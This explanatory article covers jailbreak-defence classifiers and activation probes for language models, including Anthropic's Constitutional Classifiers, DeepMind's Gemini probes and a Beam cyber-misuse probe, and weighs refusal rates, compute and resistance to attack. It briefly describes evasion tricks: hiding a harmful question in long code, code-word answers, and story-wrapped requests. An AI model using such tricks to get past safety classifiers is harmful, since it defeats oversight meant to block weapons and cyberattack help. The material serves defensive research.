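Developers of large language models now face the same choice on a much larger scale. They train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, but users can get around this training with prompts called jailbreaks. Some developers therefore add classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers. The two scores here are the share of harmless requests that the system refuses and its resistance to jailbreaks.

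Minimising the number of errors would be a poor rule here. Suppose one request in 100,000 is a serious attempt to build a weapon. A system that wrongly refuses 0.05% of requests turns away about 50 harmless ones for every such attempt, so the developer would make fewer errors with no classifier. The classifier is worth having only because one missed request could do enormous harm, which nobody can quantify precisely.

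Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used caps instead. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to screen prompts and another to read each answer as Claude wrote it and stop the answer if it became harmful. They generated the training examples from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

An early version was very hard to defeat. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, which would get answers to all ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports included all ten answers in even half the detail that an unrestricted model gives. But this version was unusable because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai.

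For a practical version, Sharma and colleagues set limits on wrong refusals and chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. On one collection of real conversations, for example, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point of refusals. The resulting system blocked 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training data, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation.

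People spent thousands of hours attacking the version that refused too much, but the practical version faced only automated attacks, on questions about chemical weapons. The researchers also seem to have set the practical version's thresholds using the same jailbreak collection that the test prompts came from, which would make the 95% slightly optimistic.

The successor went through both kinds of test. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first found two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could scatter a harmful question across a long piece of computer code and ask the model to reassemble it. They could also have the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question.

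A prompt that uses such tricks may get the attacker poor advice, much as heavily misspelt spam persuades fewer readers. Two jailbreaks of this kind lowered Claude's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

To close the gaps, Cunningham and colleagues built an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the question. It used 50% more compute than the older pair, so they put a classifier that needed less compute in front of it, which passed on only the suspicious tenth of the traffic. In the final version, a linear classifier that needs even less compute does the first screening. The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

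| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 28 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The two-stage system beats the older pair and the exchange classifier in every column, so only it and the final system remain on the Pareto frontier. The final system costs an eighth as much to run but refuses about 14 more requests per 100,000. That is probably a good trade-off for a company with heavy traffic.

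There is weaker evidence that the final system is also more secure. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 queries, over an estimated 1,736 hours. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the two-stage system, they would still have found one or none almost half the time. No jailbreak in this test got all eight answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The same was true of the two-stage system in its own test, but experts outside the programme later used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for it.

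The drop in refusals since 2025 is also only partly due to the new design. The 2025 classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, and the final system refuses 0.05% of requests. But the version of the older design that Cunningham and colleagues built for comparison already refused only 0.073%.

### Why probes work with larger models

The linear classifier in the final system is a probe, a small classifier whose features are the values a language model computes internally as it processes text. For each token (a word or part of a word), the probe calculates w·x + b, as a spam filter does with word features, and converts the result to a probability as logistic regression does. Claude computes the internal values anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a medium-sized model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while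 a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

The probe alone resisted about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two classifiers made different mistakes, and averaging their scores stopped more jailbreaks than using either alone. The final system therefore runs the probe on everything, sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and decides those cases by a weighted average of both scores.

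One classifier reads the model's internal values and the other reads the text, so an attacker has to find a prompt that gets past the combination. Averaging several linear spam filters, by contrast, only produces another linear filter. The results on recorded jailbreaks may slightly overstate the benefit, because Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair of classifiers on the same data they used to compare them. However, equal weights did nearly as well.

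In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They set each probe's threshold using a weighted sum of errors. The weights were 50 for a flag on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a flag on a legitimate security question that resembles an attack. Flagging an extra percentage point of ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as missing an extra ten percentage points of attacks.

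The table shows four of the classifiers. The long inputs often had more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. In the disguised attacks, a language model had rewritten a harmful request as part of a story.

| Classifier | Ordinary long inputs flagged | Attacks in long inputs missed | Disguised attacks missed | Combined test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
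| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
| Selected nonlinear probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

An average over all tokens hides a short attack. If 100 tokens score 5 and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is still about −0.999. Taking the highest moving average avoids this, but a very long harmless input has many chances to produce one high score. The selected probe transforms the internal values with a small neural network, then calculates a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

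The choice between these probes depends heavily on the weights. Across the five kinds of attack in the test, the linear probe with the moving average missed an average of 7% of attacks, and the selected probe missed 17%. The linear probe lost because it flagged so much ordinary traffic. A developer who could send every flagged request to a second classifier, as Anthropic does, might prefer the linear probe.

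Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model prompted to act as a classifier. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Flash. Together they had a slightly lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. To keep choosing separate from reporting, the researchers used different kinds of data for setting the thresholds and for the final test. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini, but the researchers say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

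The newest probe goes further towards replacing the larger model. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built one for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. It keeps a running memory of the conversation, so each score reflects earlier messages as well as the current token. They trained it on about a million labelled passages from long sessions in which a model carries out computer tasks. With thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, and the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. When the probe ran on an extra graphics card, it reduced Beam's output speed by 0.6%.

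Part of that lead may come from the labels, because the same automated judge labelled the training and test passages. The probe had therefore learned how the judge labelled borderline cases, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy. The probe flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions, compared with 0.03% for Kimi K3, although Kimi K3 scored whole sessions in that test. On single requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed.

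Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. With the probe in place, the estimated share of attack attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had never seen the probe, so these figures do not show how well it would work against prompts designed to evade it. Even without such prompts, the attacker had at least one unflagged success on 16 of the 88 harmful tasks.
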